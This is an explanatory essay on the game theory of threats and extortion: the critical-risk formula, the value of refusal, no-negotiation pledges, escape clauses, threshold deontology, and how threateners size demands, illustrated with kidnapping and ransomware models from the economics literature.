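# Capitulation thresholds: when agents that refuse threats give in, and why they keep the limit secret

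## What is a capitulation threshold?

A capitulation threshold is the level of threatened harm at which an agent that normally refuses threats would give in. The agent may be a person, a family, a company or a government. Many such agents refuse as a policy because giving in to one extortioner encourages others, but some would still give in to avert a severe enough loss. Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, provides most of the tools for working out where the threshold is and who gains from knowing it.

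Suppose an aid charity works in a dangerous region and says publicly that it never pays ransoms. A gang steals a truckload of its medicine and threatens to burn the truck unless the charity pays $50,000. The charity refuses, and the gang burns the truck. A year later the same gang seizes a nurse and her two small children and demands the same sum. The charity still says that it never pays, but its board secretly agreed long ago to pay rather than let a child die. The charity does refuse threats, as it did with the truck, but it also has a capitulation threshold, which lies somewhere between losing a truckload of medicine and losing a nurse and her children.

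The charity here is the target, the agent that must yield to the threat or refuse. The gang is the threatener, the agent that makes a demand and threatens harm if the target refuses. The demand, written D, is what the target gives up by yielding. The magnitude, written H, is the harm the target suffers if the threatener carries out the threat. D and H must be in the same units, but these need not be money. The board's H includes three lives and its own grief, and its D includes the embarrassment of having broken its word.

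### Ellsberg's game

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the basic game in a 1959 lecture, which the RAND Corporation reprinted in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. The lecture covers any use of threats to influence a choice, including deterrence between states. In the game, the target can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the target's answer or punish it.

One of his examples came from a newspaper. In December 1958 an elderly woman passed a note to a bank teller in New York. According to the note, the glass in front of her held acid, which she would throw in his face unless he filled a bag with cash, and she had two men with her in the bank. The teller handed over $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, puts illustrative numbers on the teller's losses:

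| | She accepts his answer | She punishes him |
|---|---|---|
| He complies | 20 | (she has no reason to) |
| He resists | 0 | 100 |

The 0 and the 100 only fix the scale, so the 20 is the only informative number. In the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, someone who rates a loss at 20 on this scale is indifferent between suffering it for certain and taking a one-in-five chance of the worst outcome.

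The teller does not know whether she will throw the acid. His probability that she will, if he refuses, is the threat's credibility, p. If he refuses, he loses H with probability p and nothing otherwise, so his expected loss is pH. If he complies, he loses D. He should therefore yield when

pH > D.

If D is 20 and H is 100, the condition holds when p is greater than 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk", using "risk" as economists do, to mean probability.

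The credibility in the formula is the target's belief, which may have little to do with the facts. When the woman in the bank case tried a second robbery, the police found that her glass held tap water, as the economist Tim Harford recounts in a column published by InvestSMART as *The art of blackmail* (2013). Another robber of the time convinced a teller that a comb in his waistband was a gun. Harford also points out that tellers had little to lose by complying, since the money was not theirs. When D is tiny, the critical risk is tiny too, so even a far-fetched threat is enough. Banks responded with locks, alarms and other systems that staff could not override.

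The rule assumes that the target will be safe after yielding. If the threatener may still inflict the harm with probability q after the target complies, the expected loss from complying is D + qH, and the condition for yielding becomes (p − q)H > D. If the teller thought the woman was 50% likely to throw the acid when refused and 40% likely to throw it even if he complied, complying would reduce his expected loss from the acid by only 10, less than the 20 he would lose by complying. Similarly, a target gains nothing by paying a kidnapper who kills as often after payment as without it.

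The rule is also one-shot, meaning it treats the threat as the last one the target will ever face. The value of refusal, R, is what the target gains from facing fewer threats later because it refused now. If R is positive, the target will hold out against some harms that would make it give in under the one-shot rule.

### Three readings of one rule

The inequality pH > D contains three quantities, and fixing any two sets a limit on the third. Suppose the teller puts the credibility of the acid threat at one in four.

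| Reading | Formula | For the teller | What he faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical probability: how likely the harm must be | D/H | 20/100 = 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Capitulation threshold, T: how large the harm must be | D/p | 20/0.25 = 80 | 100 |
| Reservation price: the largest demand he would meet | pH | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 20 |

He gives in on every reading because the readings are all the same test. On a graph with harm along the bottom and the demand up the side, the rule is a straight line from the origin with slope p, and the target yields to any combination below the line. The threshold is the harm at which the line reaches a given demand, and the reservation price is the height of the line at a given harm. A capitulation threshold therefore always depends on the demand. The charity might pay $50,000 to save the nurse but refuse to pay $50 million, while valuing her the same in both cases.

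The rule can also be stated as odds. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists three conditions under which extortion works well, one of which is that the target has little to gain by holding out compared with what it could lose. Relative to giving in, the teller gains 20 if he refuses and she walks away, and loses 80 if she does not. Odds of 20 to 80 correspond to a probability of one in five, the same critical risk as before.

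Because the readings are linked, an adversary that learns one of them can work out others. If the gang discovers that the charity would pay $50,000 to avert a harm it values at $200,000, it can divide the first figure by the second to get a credibility of one in four. It can then estimate that the charity would pay up to $500,000 to avert a harm ten times as large, even if the charity has never written that figure down. The estimate is rough, because the charity may find the gang more believable when it threatens trucks than when it threatens children, and because any value the charity places on refusing is a second unknown. Still, it gets the gang close to the charity's reservation price, which is the number it most wants. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes coercers as wanting both the largest concession they can get and to avoid a fight, which becomes likelier as they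 ask for more. The reservation price is the most they can demand before the target would rather refuse.

### The threatener's costs

The woman with the glass had nothing to gain from throwing it if the teller refused. Her best course would have been to leave and try another bank, since an assault could only lengthen her sentence. The execution cost, e, is the cost to a threatener of carrying out a threat that has been refused. The preparation cost, c, is the cost of becoming able to threaten a harm of a given size. A glass of water takes almost no preparation. Seizing a family takes men, vehicles and weeks of watching, and the gang has spent all of that before the charity answers. The execution cost arises only if the charity refuses.

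This difference in timing explains why threats can be so large. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), following the economist Thomas Schelling, define a threat as a response rule whose threatened action hurts both sides. If the threat works, the threatener never carries out the action, so there is no obvious limit to how harmful it can be. The threatener has reason to limit it only because the target may refuse anyway, or the harm may happen by accident.

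A high execution cost also makes a threat hard to believe, which Ellsberg regarded as the threatener's central problem. He listed four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seem irrational, as he thought Hitler did by actually being irrational. Binding oneself is the clearest case of commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not take. Targets can commit themselves too. Either side may also rely on reputation, which is what others believe about an agent's future responses, given its past ones. A gang that burned the last truck bore the execution cost once, but its threats may be more believable for years afterward.

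In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Ellsberg later applied these quantities to two crises in which he had taken part. American pressure got Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but in 1964–65 it failed to make North Vietnam, a far weaker opponent, stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Ellsberg described the coercer's task as raising the risk its opponent perceives above that opponent's critical risk. The Soviet leaders could comply without endangering their state. North Vietnam's critical risk seemed much higher and the risk it perceived much lower, and Washington could do little to change either. He added that many American officials had misjudged how much was at stake for Hanoi. This is a participant's explanation after the fact, not a test of the theory, but it illustrates that the power to inflict an enormous H does not guarantee compliance if D is also enormous.

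### Threats, warnings, trade and penalties

An agent that refuses threats must be able to recognize them, and many sentences of the form "do this, or that will happen" are not threats.

Some statements that sound like threats are warnings. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller argues that a warning informs someone about the game they are already in, while a threat changes the game. Schiller imagines one person on a rope bridge who sees another about to step onto it and shouts that it will break. This is a warning because it describes the world as it already is. Shouting "I'll push you" would be a threat, because the speaker can still decide whether to push after the other person steps on. The same fact can therefore be a threat from one person and a warning from another. A villager who tells the charity what the gang plans to do is warning it, and a policy of refusing threats gives the charity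 no reason to ignore him. Schiller admits that the distinction is less clear when people report their own settled intentions, as on a sign that says trespassers will be shot.

Ordinary trade differs from a threat in how its outcomes compare with the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the demand. A merchant who offers the charity a truckload of medicine for $50,000 also withholds something until the charity pays, but if the charity declines, it is in the same position as if the merchant had never called. If the gang had never called, the charity would have had both its money and its truck, and every outcome the gang leaves open is worse than that.

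Some penalties are ones the other side would impose anyway. Suppose a lender writes to a borrower who is months behind, saying it will take the house unless the borrower pays. The letter is conditional and unpleasant, but the lender recovers its money by selling the house, so its execution cost is below zero. It would repossess even if it knew that no letter could persuade the borrower to pay. A borrower who refuses on principle therefore loses the house without deterring anyone. If the house were instead worth less than the cost of seizing and selling it, and the lender went ahead only to frighten its other borrowers, the letter would be much more like a threat, even under the same contract, because the lender would gain from the seizure only through its effect on what borrowers pay.

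The classification depends on the baseline, and people choose baselines differently. Suppose a stranger stands by a pond where a child is drowning and asks the parent for $1,000 to wade in. He is threatening to withhold a rescue if he would have saved the child for nothing when he saw no chance of payment, and selling a rescue if he would have walked on. Anyone whose baseline is what he *ought* to do will call it extortion in both cases. When firefighters strike, the union and the city each use what they think the other owes as the baseline, and each accuses the other of holding the public to ransom.

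For an agent deciding which demands to refuse, the most useful baseline is probably what the other side would have done if it had expected no response, because refusal can only deter harm that someone inflicts or prepares in order to get a response. Nobody can observe this baseline directly, and threateners have good reason to misrepresent it. For example, a gang might disguise a ransom threat as an offer by claiming that it kills all its captives as a matter of creed but will make an exception for $50,000.

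The baseline does not affect the one-shot rule. Shifting it changes the value of yielding and of refusing by the same amount, so the test pH > D gives the same result whether the other party is a gang, a merchant or a lender. The distinction between threats and trade matters when the target has a policy for threats that it does not apply to trade. It may also matter if people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, as prospect theory holds. Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, built prospect theory into formal models of deterrence and found that the decision whether to issue a threat can depend on very small changes in the value of the status quo.

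### Private and sensitive information

The charity's threshold is private information, meaning that the gang can only estimate it. The gang's real willingness to kill is also private information, which the charity has to estimate. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gave the idea of critical risk a firmer basis by including it in a model of a nuclear crisis in which states bargain with incomplete information.

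Private information is also sensitive if disclosing it would change how others treat its owner, to the owner's loss. The rent on the charity's office is private, but disclosing it would almost certainly be harmless. The board's minutes are sensitive if reading them would lead the gang to take nurses instead of trucks, or to ask for more. If the threshold were so high that no gang in the region could reach it, disclosing the same minutes might do no damage. Because the three readings of the rule are so closely tied, a document can be sensitive without mentioning a threshold. A reader could roughly infer the p the board has in mind from a consultant's memo on how often this gang kills its hostages, and could get some idea of the reservation price from an unexplained reserve fund in the accounts.

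## Why would an agent that refuses threats yield to a large one?

The charity let its truck burn because, if it had paid, other gangs would have learned that a stolen truck was worth $50,000. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe early models of hostage negotiation in which terrorists likewise estimate what a government will concede from what governments have conceded before. Each payment raises the next threatener's estimate, and the value of refusal, R, is what the target saves by not raising it.

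Suppose that paying once would lead to three more demands, each costing the target 10. By refusing now, it avoids all three, so R is 30. If nobody else will hear of the refusal, or if the charity is about to leave the region for good, R is close to zero.

Under the one-shot rule, refusing cost the target pH. It now costs pH − R, so the target should yield when

pH > D + R,

which makes the capitulation threshold

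T = (D + R)/p.

With a demand of 10, an R of 30 and a credibility of 0.8, the threshold is (10 + 30)/0.8 = 50. If R were zero, it would be 10/0.8 = 12.5. Concern for the future quadruples the harm the target will risk, but the target would still yield to a threatened harm of 60.

| Value of refusal (D = 10) | Threshold if p = 0.8 | Threshold if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 30 | 50 | 100 |
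| 300 | 387.5 | 775 |

The reservation price also changes, from pH to pH − R. On the graph of harm against demand, the line keeps its slope but moves down by R, so it meets the bottom axis at a harm of R/p, or 37.5 in the example. Below that point the target would refuse to pay even a trivial sum. Someone who saw it face only small threats would conclude that it never pays, but at a harm of 100 it would pay up to 50.

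### Could the threshold be infinite?

The threshold is finite as long as R is finite. R usually is, because refusing cannot prevent more threats than would otherwise have come, and most targets care less about losses in ten years than about losses today.

R could grow with the harm. If the charity pays a ransom for a nurse, gangs learn to take nurses, which is worse for the charity than if they learn to take trucks. Suppose R is a fixed fraction r of H. The condition for yielding becomes (p − r)H > D, and if r is at least as large as p, no harm is big enough to satisfy it. But R can stay proportional to H at every size only if there are always more threateners able to inflict harm on the same scale. Many gangs can steal a truck but very few can hold a city hostage, so for most targets R probably grows more slowly than H once the harm is very large.

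Some threats, if carried out, would also prevent the agent from gaining R. If the gang threatens to wipe out the charity, the charity benefits from a reputation for refusing only if it survives. Its expected benefit from refusing is then (1 − p)R, which in the example is 6 instead of 30, and the threshold falls from 50 to 20.

### The pledge never to negotiate

Governments have made some of the best-known promises to refuse. The United States has long said that it will never negotiate with hostage-takers or give in to them, and Israel has taken the same position. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy in advance. Their game has two players, a government and a terrorist group, who move in this order:

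1. The government decides how much to spend on deterrence, meaning measures that make a hostage mission more likely to fail.
2. The group estimates its chances of seizing hostages and of winning a concession, and attacks if its expected payoff is positive.
3. If the group attacks, the mission either fails or succeeds in taking hostages. The government's spending determines the odds.
4. If the group has hostages, the government concedes or refuses.

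The game can therefore end with no attack, a failed attack, a concession or a refusal.

To illustrate the group's decision with invented numbers, suppose a mission has an even chance of success, the group gains 100 from a concession, and it loses 20 if the mission fails or the government refuses its demand. If the group is certain that the government will refuse, it expects to lose 20 either way, so it does not attack. It breaks even if it thinks the government has a one in three chance of conceding after a successful mission, and it attacks if it thinks the chance is higher. A government that pledges never to negotiate is trying to bring that estimate down to zero.

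The government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be, so it does not yet know how much harm refusing will do. With the figures used above, a government that places a value of 40 on the hostages' lives will keep its word, because the expected harm of 32 is less than D + R = 40. If the hostages are a classroom of children and the value is 100, the expected harm is 80, and the government will regret the pledge. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the government has to carry it out.

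Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that were willing to make concessions even though they were among the firmest advocates of refusing. During the Irangate affair of 1985–86, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. In May 1974, Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot.

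A group that understands all this will estimate its chance of a concession from the government's threshold. Suppose it cannot choose its hostages and is equally likely to take hostages of any value from 0 to 100. If the threshold is 50, the group has a 50% chance of a concession, so it attacks. If the threshold is 70, its chance is only 30%, which is below the break-even point, so it does not attack. The government can therefore deter this group even if it would give in to some threats. This fails if the group can choose its hostages, because it will then look for some worth more than 70.

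Sandler and Arce list the conditions under which the pledge would deter hostage-taking completely:

- The terrorists believe it. This may require a constitutional amendment, or a penalty heavy enough to stop the government from going back on its word.
- Neither side is uncertain about the payoffs, so the cost of refusing never takes the government by surprise.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions, and get nothing out of publicity or martyrdom.
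- The government spends enough on deterrence to make every mission fail.

The last condition is strange because a government that could stop every mission would hardly need a pledge. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. On the fourth, Laster (2013) notes in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, that countries that refuse to negotiate and spend heavily on deterrence still suffer attacks.

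Lapan and Sandler also considered a version with several periods, in which conceding damages a government's reputation. This damage adds something like R to the cost of conceding. Laster takes the result to suggest that a reputation for never conceding might be worth building, but she notes that Lapan and Sandler did not analyze the repeated game in detail. Steinberg's (2015) model in *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* is more pessimistic, because a strict policy of refusing to negotiate never lowers the government's costs. He assumes that the group starts out wanting political change, so the result probably applies better to an insurgency than to a gang that wants cash.

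In a later model, from 1993, Lapan and Sandler derive a threshold from a different source, the government's uncertainty about how strong the terrorists are. The government has to infer their strength from their attacks. If it knew that they could eventually force it to surrender, it would do best to concede immediately and avoid the damage. Sandler and Arce explain that in one equilibrium the government surrenders to any group whose first attacks exceed a certain size, and that it prefers this to an equilibrium in which it never surrenders. It will sometimes regret surrendering, because a weak group can use up most of its resources on an impressive first attack. Better intelligence would reduce these mistakes.

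### Rules with an escape clause

Governments have a similar problem with monetary policy. A government would like to promise low inflation, but once firms and unions have signed contracts based on that promise, it is tempted to stimulate the economy anyway. The firms and unions expect this, so they build inflation into their contracts from the start. A strict rule would solve the problem, but no government wants to follow one through a war or a banking collapse.

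Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, describes a compromise that she first modeled in 1992. The government hands monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the banker at a political cost. After a small shock, overruling the banker isn't worth that cost, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. If a shock is large enough to make overruling worthwhile, the banker gives way just enough to remove the government's reason to act. Like R, the cost of overruling the banker protects the rule against ordinary pressure but not against extreme pressure.

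Governments could commit more strongly to an exchange rate rule, so that abandoning it would do more damage. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, explain why they often choose not to. Circumstances can change, and a government that expects to need to abandon the rule one day will not want doing so to be ruinous.

The escape clause can also backfire, because when people expect the government to use it, a smaller shock is enough to trigger it. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld 1991) models a government that fixes its exchange rate and suffers a political penalty if it devalues. Three things push it to devalue: a permanent shortfall in employment, the latest shock to the economy, and the devaluation that workers expect and have built into their wages. In units chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the government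 devalues when the square of the total pressure exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100, so the total must exceed 10, and the permanent shortfall is 2. A shock must then exceed 8 to force a devaluation if workers expect none, but only 3 if they expect a devaluation of 5.

Expecting the rule to break therefore makes it more likely to break, which helps to justify the expectation. Obstfeld found that the same political penalty for breaking the rule could produce either the best possible escape clause or an outcome far worse than a permanently fixed rate, with high unemployment even in periods without a devaluation.

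The charity's threshold could similarly depend on what gangs already believe about it, even if the board's feelings about its staff stay the same. If every gang believes that the charity pays, a single refusal will change few minds, so R is small, the threshold is low and the charity pays. If every gang believes that it refuses, a single payment would change many minds across the region, so R is large, the threshold is high and the charity refuses.

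The comparison with central banks has limits, though. Lohmann thinks a government keeps to its rule because an audience will punish it for breaking the rule, and that a well-informed audience can excuse a breach made for a good reason. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its monetary targets, explained why to the specialists who followed it, and kept its reputation. The charity's donors might be equally understanding if it paid to save a child. But the audience that determines R is other gangs, who only need to learn that the charity pays for children and don't care whether the payment was justified.

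Accidental shocks are also not chosen to trigger the clause. German reunification put the French franc's peg to the mark under great strain, but nobody arranged reunification in order to break the peg. A gang that knows the charity will make an exception for children, however, can target children. Lohmann praises institutions that contain a *Sollbruchstelle*, a German engineering term for a part designed to break first under stress to protect the rest of the machine. Such a part is useful against accidents, but a saboteur who knows where it is will aim for it. Currency speculators fall in between, since they do not cause the original shock but can add to the pressure once they think a government is near its limit.

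### Moral rules and their limits

So far R has been a matter of self-interest. But many people who refuse threats would say they do so because giving in is wrong, and moral philosophers disagree about whether a rule against giving in has a limit.

Sunstein (2025) wrote *Is Resistance Futile?* after the Trump administration threatened law firms and universities with severe penalties. He contrasts three ways of responding to extortion. An act utilitarian chooses whichever act has the best consequences, and will often capitulate. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if people generally followed it, which may mean resisting even when resistance looks hopeless in the individual case. A deontologist holds that some acts are right or wrong regardless of consequences, and may refuse for that reason alone.

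The first two differ in what they count toward R. Suppose one law firm's refusal discourages further threats, and this benefit is worth 30 in total, shared equally by ten firms. A firm that counts only its own share has an R of 3 and a threshold of 16.25, while a firm that counts the benefit to all ten has an R of 30 and a threshold of 50. But if the government would back off only when most firms refuse, one firm's refusal accomplishes almost nothing, and even an act utilitarian will have a threshold near 12.5. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if all the firms refused, and finds a much larger benefit.

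Sunstein thinks that act utilitarianism can paralyze people for this reason. He cites the historian Alan Beyerchen's work on German physicists under Hitler, most of whom regarded open protest as suicidal and kept quiet. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had watched Germans ask what good their opposition would do, said he concluded in 1931 that Hitler would take power because nobody would resist. Sunstein does not claim that resistance would have worked. Extortionists sometimes carry out their threats, and people who refuse to yield can be ruined if few others join them, even when everyone would have been safe if all had refused.

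He also considers demands so extreme that an institution might prefer destruction, such as government control of a university's hiring and curriculum. The university might accept certain destruction rather than agree, or it might accept at most a 90% chance of destruction, or at most 20%. These maximum probabilities are Ellsberg's critical risks. As in North Vietnam's case, a large enough D is reason to hold out even without any rule. A university that would accept a 20% risk of closing but not a 50% risk still has a limit.

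Deontologists disagree about whether duties have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes absolutists such as Kant, who keep to a duty even if the result is a catastrophe, and threshold deontologists, who keep to it until the consequences become dire enough and then judge by the consequences. For a threshold deontologist, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Some versions use one fixed threshold for every duty, while others use a sliding scale, on which a more serious wrong requires a greater catastrophe to justify. The sliding scale resembles the formula for T, in which a larger demand raises the threshold. For example, a charity that would pay money to save one nurse might refuse to hand over a second nurse in exchange for the first.

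Critics of threshold deontology ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) summarizes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are arbitrary additions, which rescue the theory from awkward cases but don't follow from anything in it. The objection is weaker against a capitulation threshold, which follows from D, R and p even if nobody can estimate them precisely. A deontologist can't easily give the same answer, because a duty whose limit is calculated from harms and benefits looks a lot like consequentialism.

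Alexander also objects that if the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 are at risk, it may be permissible to endanger one more person, because doing so would justify killing an innocent person to save all thousand. This seems absurd as moral reasoning, but it is a practical tactic for a threatener, who can take one more hostage if the target will not yield for 999.

### Breaking points

A person may also give in without deciding that it is right or worthwhile. A prisoner who has resolved to say nothing may talk after enough pain or enough nights without sleep, and regret it as soon as the pressure stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some situations are so horrifying that they lie beyond morality and even beyond reason, and that people in them simply act. The encyclopedia criticizes this as an unsatisfying theory of what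 anyone should do, but it may be a fair description of what people do.

This kind of breaking point sets an upper limit on the threshold. If the formula gives a threshold of 500 but the person on the telephone will give in at 200, a threat of 200 is enough. The charity's board might calmly calculate that it should refuse, while the director who hears a child crying on the line promises the money. An agent can also sincerely say it will never yield and still be wrong, because people have little evidence about how they would behave under pressures they have never faced.

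### The refuser nobody threatens

Someone who favors absolute refusal may reply that the large harm will never arise. Seizing hostages has a preparation cost, c. A gang that knows the target will always refuse gains nothing by spending c, so it leaves the target alone. An infinite threshold would then do the target no harm, because nobody would test it. Some supporters of logical decision theories, which assess an agent's whole policy and not just its separate acts, defend refusal this way.

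The reply works if every threatener is well informed, believes the target and cares only about gain, but real threateners often don't meet all these conditions. A gang might seize a nurse because it mistakes her for an oil executive. Another might know the charity's policy but not believe it, since any target can claim that it never pays, and some that said so have paid. A third might want something other than a concession. Sandler and Arce point out that a fanatical group may attack even if it fully believes the pledge, because it gains publicity or martyrs when the government refuses. In the earlier example, if a refused demand were worth 30 to the group instead of costing it 20, its expected payoff would be 5 even with no chance of a concession.

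In Laster's model, a terrorist may be a "kidnapper," who takes hostages only if he expects the government to pay, or, at the extreme, a "killer," who always takes hostages and kills them even after payment. Refusal won't deter the killer, but an absolute refuser loses nothing by refusing him. An absolute refuser loses out when the threatener was not deterred but would keep his side of a bargain. The mistaken gang and the disbelieving gang might fit this description, and perhaps also a group that wants publicity but would still release its hostages for a price.

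How much this matters depends on how often such threats occur. Suppose the harm is 200, the credibility is 0.8 and the demand is 10. If the absolute refuser has a 1% chance each year of facing such a threat, its expected loss is 1.6 a year. A target that pays would lose only 0.1 a year if it faced threats equally often, but its willingness to pay may attract more of them. The target that pays does worse than the absolute refuser once its own chance of being threatened rises above 16% a year. If threateners also learned to demand 100 instead of 10, it would do worse at anything above 1.6%.

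## What can an adversary do with a threshold it knows?

A target's willingness to give in attracts threats only if somebody can profit from making them. A threatener that knows the target's threshold can work out whether a threat would be profitable before committing any resources, because it knows how much harm it must be able to threaten.

The target in the earlier example has a threshold of 50 for a demand of 10. If each unit of harm costs the threatener 0.11 to prepare, a threat of 50 costs 5.5 and brings in 10, for a profit of 4.5. A threat of 49 costs nearly as much and brings in nothing, while a threat of 60 costs 6.6 and brings in the same 10. The most profitable threat is therefore exactly 50, and a threatener that had to guess the threshold would probably miss it.

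The target would be safe if its threshold were above about 91, because preparing that much harm would cost the threatener the entire 10. If harm cost only 0.05 a unit, the threshold would have to exceed 200. In general, a threshold protects the target when exceeding it costs more than the demand is worth. But the target can't simply choose a higher threshold, because that requires a higher R, and R depends on how many threats a refusal really prevents. At a credibility of 0.8, a threshold of 91 requires an R of about 63, and a threshold of 200 requires an R of 150.

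A target with a threshold of 100 would still give in to a threat of 100. If that threat costs 11 to make and the demand is fixed at 10, the target could even publish its threshold, since a threatener who wants money would lose by making the threat. But the threatener usually chooses the demand too, and can ask for more than 11.

### Raising the demand

Suppose R is 30, credibility is 0.8, and the target can pay at most 60. Up to that limit, the target will meet any demand no greater than 0.8H − 30. Each extra unit of harm costs the threatener 0.11 and raises what the target will pay by 0.8, so the threatener keeps escalating until the target is willing to pay the full 60.

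| Harm threatened | Most the target will pay | Preparation cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 30 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| 112.5 | 60 | 12.4 | 47.6 |
| 150 | 60 | 16.5 | 43.5 |

By choosing both numbers, the threatener earns about ten times as much as it did with the demand fixed at 10. *Ransom Demands by Pirates* (Golaya, 2013) treats a ransom negotiation as a bargain between one seller and one buyer. The two things that matter in that bargain are the buyer's capacity to pay, as here, and how willing each side seems to walk away.

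A target that is safe from small demands may not be safe from large ones. Suppose each unit of harm costs the adversary 0.3. A threat of 50 units would cost 15 and collect only 10, so no adversary would make it. A threat of 112.5 units would cost about 34 and collect 60. The target is safe from every demand it can afford only if each unit of harm costs the adversary more than about 0.53.

High preparation costs can therefore make threats rarer but larger, a possibility that *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises in a footnote. A gang that must spend 20 before it can seize anyone would lose money by demanding 10, so it will either make no threat or demand the full 60.

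Escalation stops sooner if each extra unit of harm costs more to prepare than the last. Suppose this cost rises with the square of the harm, so that a threat of 40 costs 8 and a threat of 80 costs 32. Beyond 80, another unit of harm costs more than the 0.8 it adds to the demand, so the threatener stops there, collects 34 and earns only 2 after costs.

The threatener does best with a demand that leaves the target almost indifferent between paying and refusing, so the threatener takes nearly everything the target would gain from a settlement. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) reaches this result for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the criminals make one final demand, they can set it arbitrarily close to the most the victim is willing to pay. If the two sides haggle and the criminals are patient, the ransom still ends up close to that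 amount.

Some criminals spend a good deal to find out a victim's threshold. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers who use shareholder reports, and the financial information and business plans they find on a company's network, to estimate how much the company values its data.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The target in these examples can only pay or refuse. The economist Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, also let it make a counter-offer. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out his game, which runs as follows:

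1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, announces a demand, D.
2. The family offers any amount from nothing up to D.
3. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger at a low offer. The probability is a(1 − offer/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes his temper. It is zero if the family offers the full demand and a if the family offers nothing.
4. If he keeps his temper, he chooses between killing the hostage and releasing the hostage for the amount offered. Killing gains him nothing, so he takes the money.
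5. The police catch him with probability s, whether or not he killed the hostage. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

Suppose the family puts the hostage's death at a loss of 100, a is 0.6 and s is 0.25. The family's best offer then depends on the demand:

| Demand | Best offer | Chance that the hostage dies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | the full demand | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 30% |
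| 110 | 30 | 44% |
| 200 or more | nothing | 60% |

A kidnapper who asks for more than 50 gets a smaller offer and may end up killing the hostage for nothing. His best demand is the largest one that the family will meet in full:

D = aH / ((1 + a)(1 − s)),

which is 60/(1.6 × 0.75) = 50. If the family could only pay or refuse, it would pay up to 80, so the option of making a lower offer saves it 30. It has this advantage because a low offer only sometimes provokes the kidnapper. The demand is still proportional to the harm, so a kidnapper who can threaten twice as much harm can ask for twice as much money.

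When both sides know all the numbers, the family pays in full and the hostage always survives. The hostage is in danger only if the kidnapper asks for too much. If he wrongly believed that the family counted the death as a loss of 160, he would demand 80, and the hostage would have a 30% chance of dying. In this model, a kidnapper who knows the family's limit takes more money than one who underestimates it, but is less dangerous to the hostage than one who overestimates it.

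The kidnapper can collect a ransom only because of his temper, which *a* measures. If *a* were zero, he would never kill, the family would know it, and he could collect nothing. The parameter puts a number on the last remedy Ellsberg listed, which is to seem irrational.

Better policing raises the kidnapper's demand, because the family is more likely to recover its money and so will pay more. If the chance of capture rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the demand rises from 50 to 75. The kidnapper's expected takings stay at 37.5, but he is now twice as likely to go to prison. If he counts prison as a loss of 100, he would have kidnapped before the change but not after it.

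Iqbal and colleagues extended the game by letting the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage lives. A general improvement in policing makes families more willing to pay, but extra effort to catch kidnappers who kill does not. If the police were more likely to catch kidnappers who released their hostages than those who killed them, even a calm kidnapper might do better by killing.

### When extortion is feasible

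Selten's kidnapper pays nothing to prepare, and his temper stands in for credibility. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* looks instead at what each side stands to gain and lose. In its main example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Her execution cost, e, is therefore $500. Three ratios describe her position:

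| Ratio | Formula | Alice and Bob | Favors the threatener if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can gain, against what she can lose | D/e | 2 | above 1 |
| What he saves if he refuses and she backs down, against what he loses if she doesn't | D/(H − D) | 0.11 | below 1 |
| Harm to him, against cost to her | H/e | 20 | above 1 |

According to the essay, extortion works well only if all three factors are favorable. If the button cost Alice $5,000, she would be risking five times what she could gain. If she demanded $9,000, Bob would have little reason to pay, because giving in would be almost as bad as the threat. If the button destroyed all of Alice's money too, Bob would hardly believe she would press it. The nuclear powers of the Cold War could do each other enormous harm, but neither could use this to demand money, because it stood to lose so much from retaliation.

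The conditions are rules of thumb, and they overlap. If the threatener gains exactly what the target gives up, the third follows from the other two, because D is larger than e and H is more than twice D, so H is more than twice e. The cut-off for the second ratio assumes, in effect, that the target sees a 50% chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. The threat of 112.5 for a demand of 60 fails this condition, with a ratio of 1.14, but the target still gives in because it puts the threat's credibility at 0.8.

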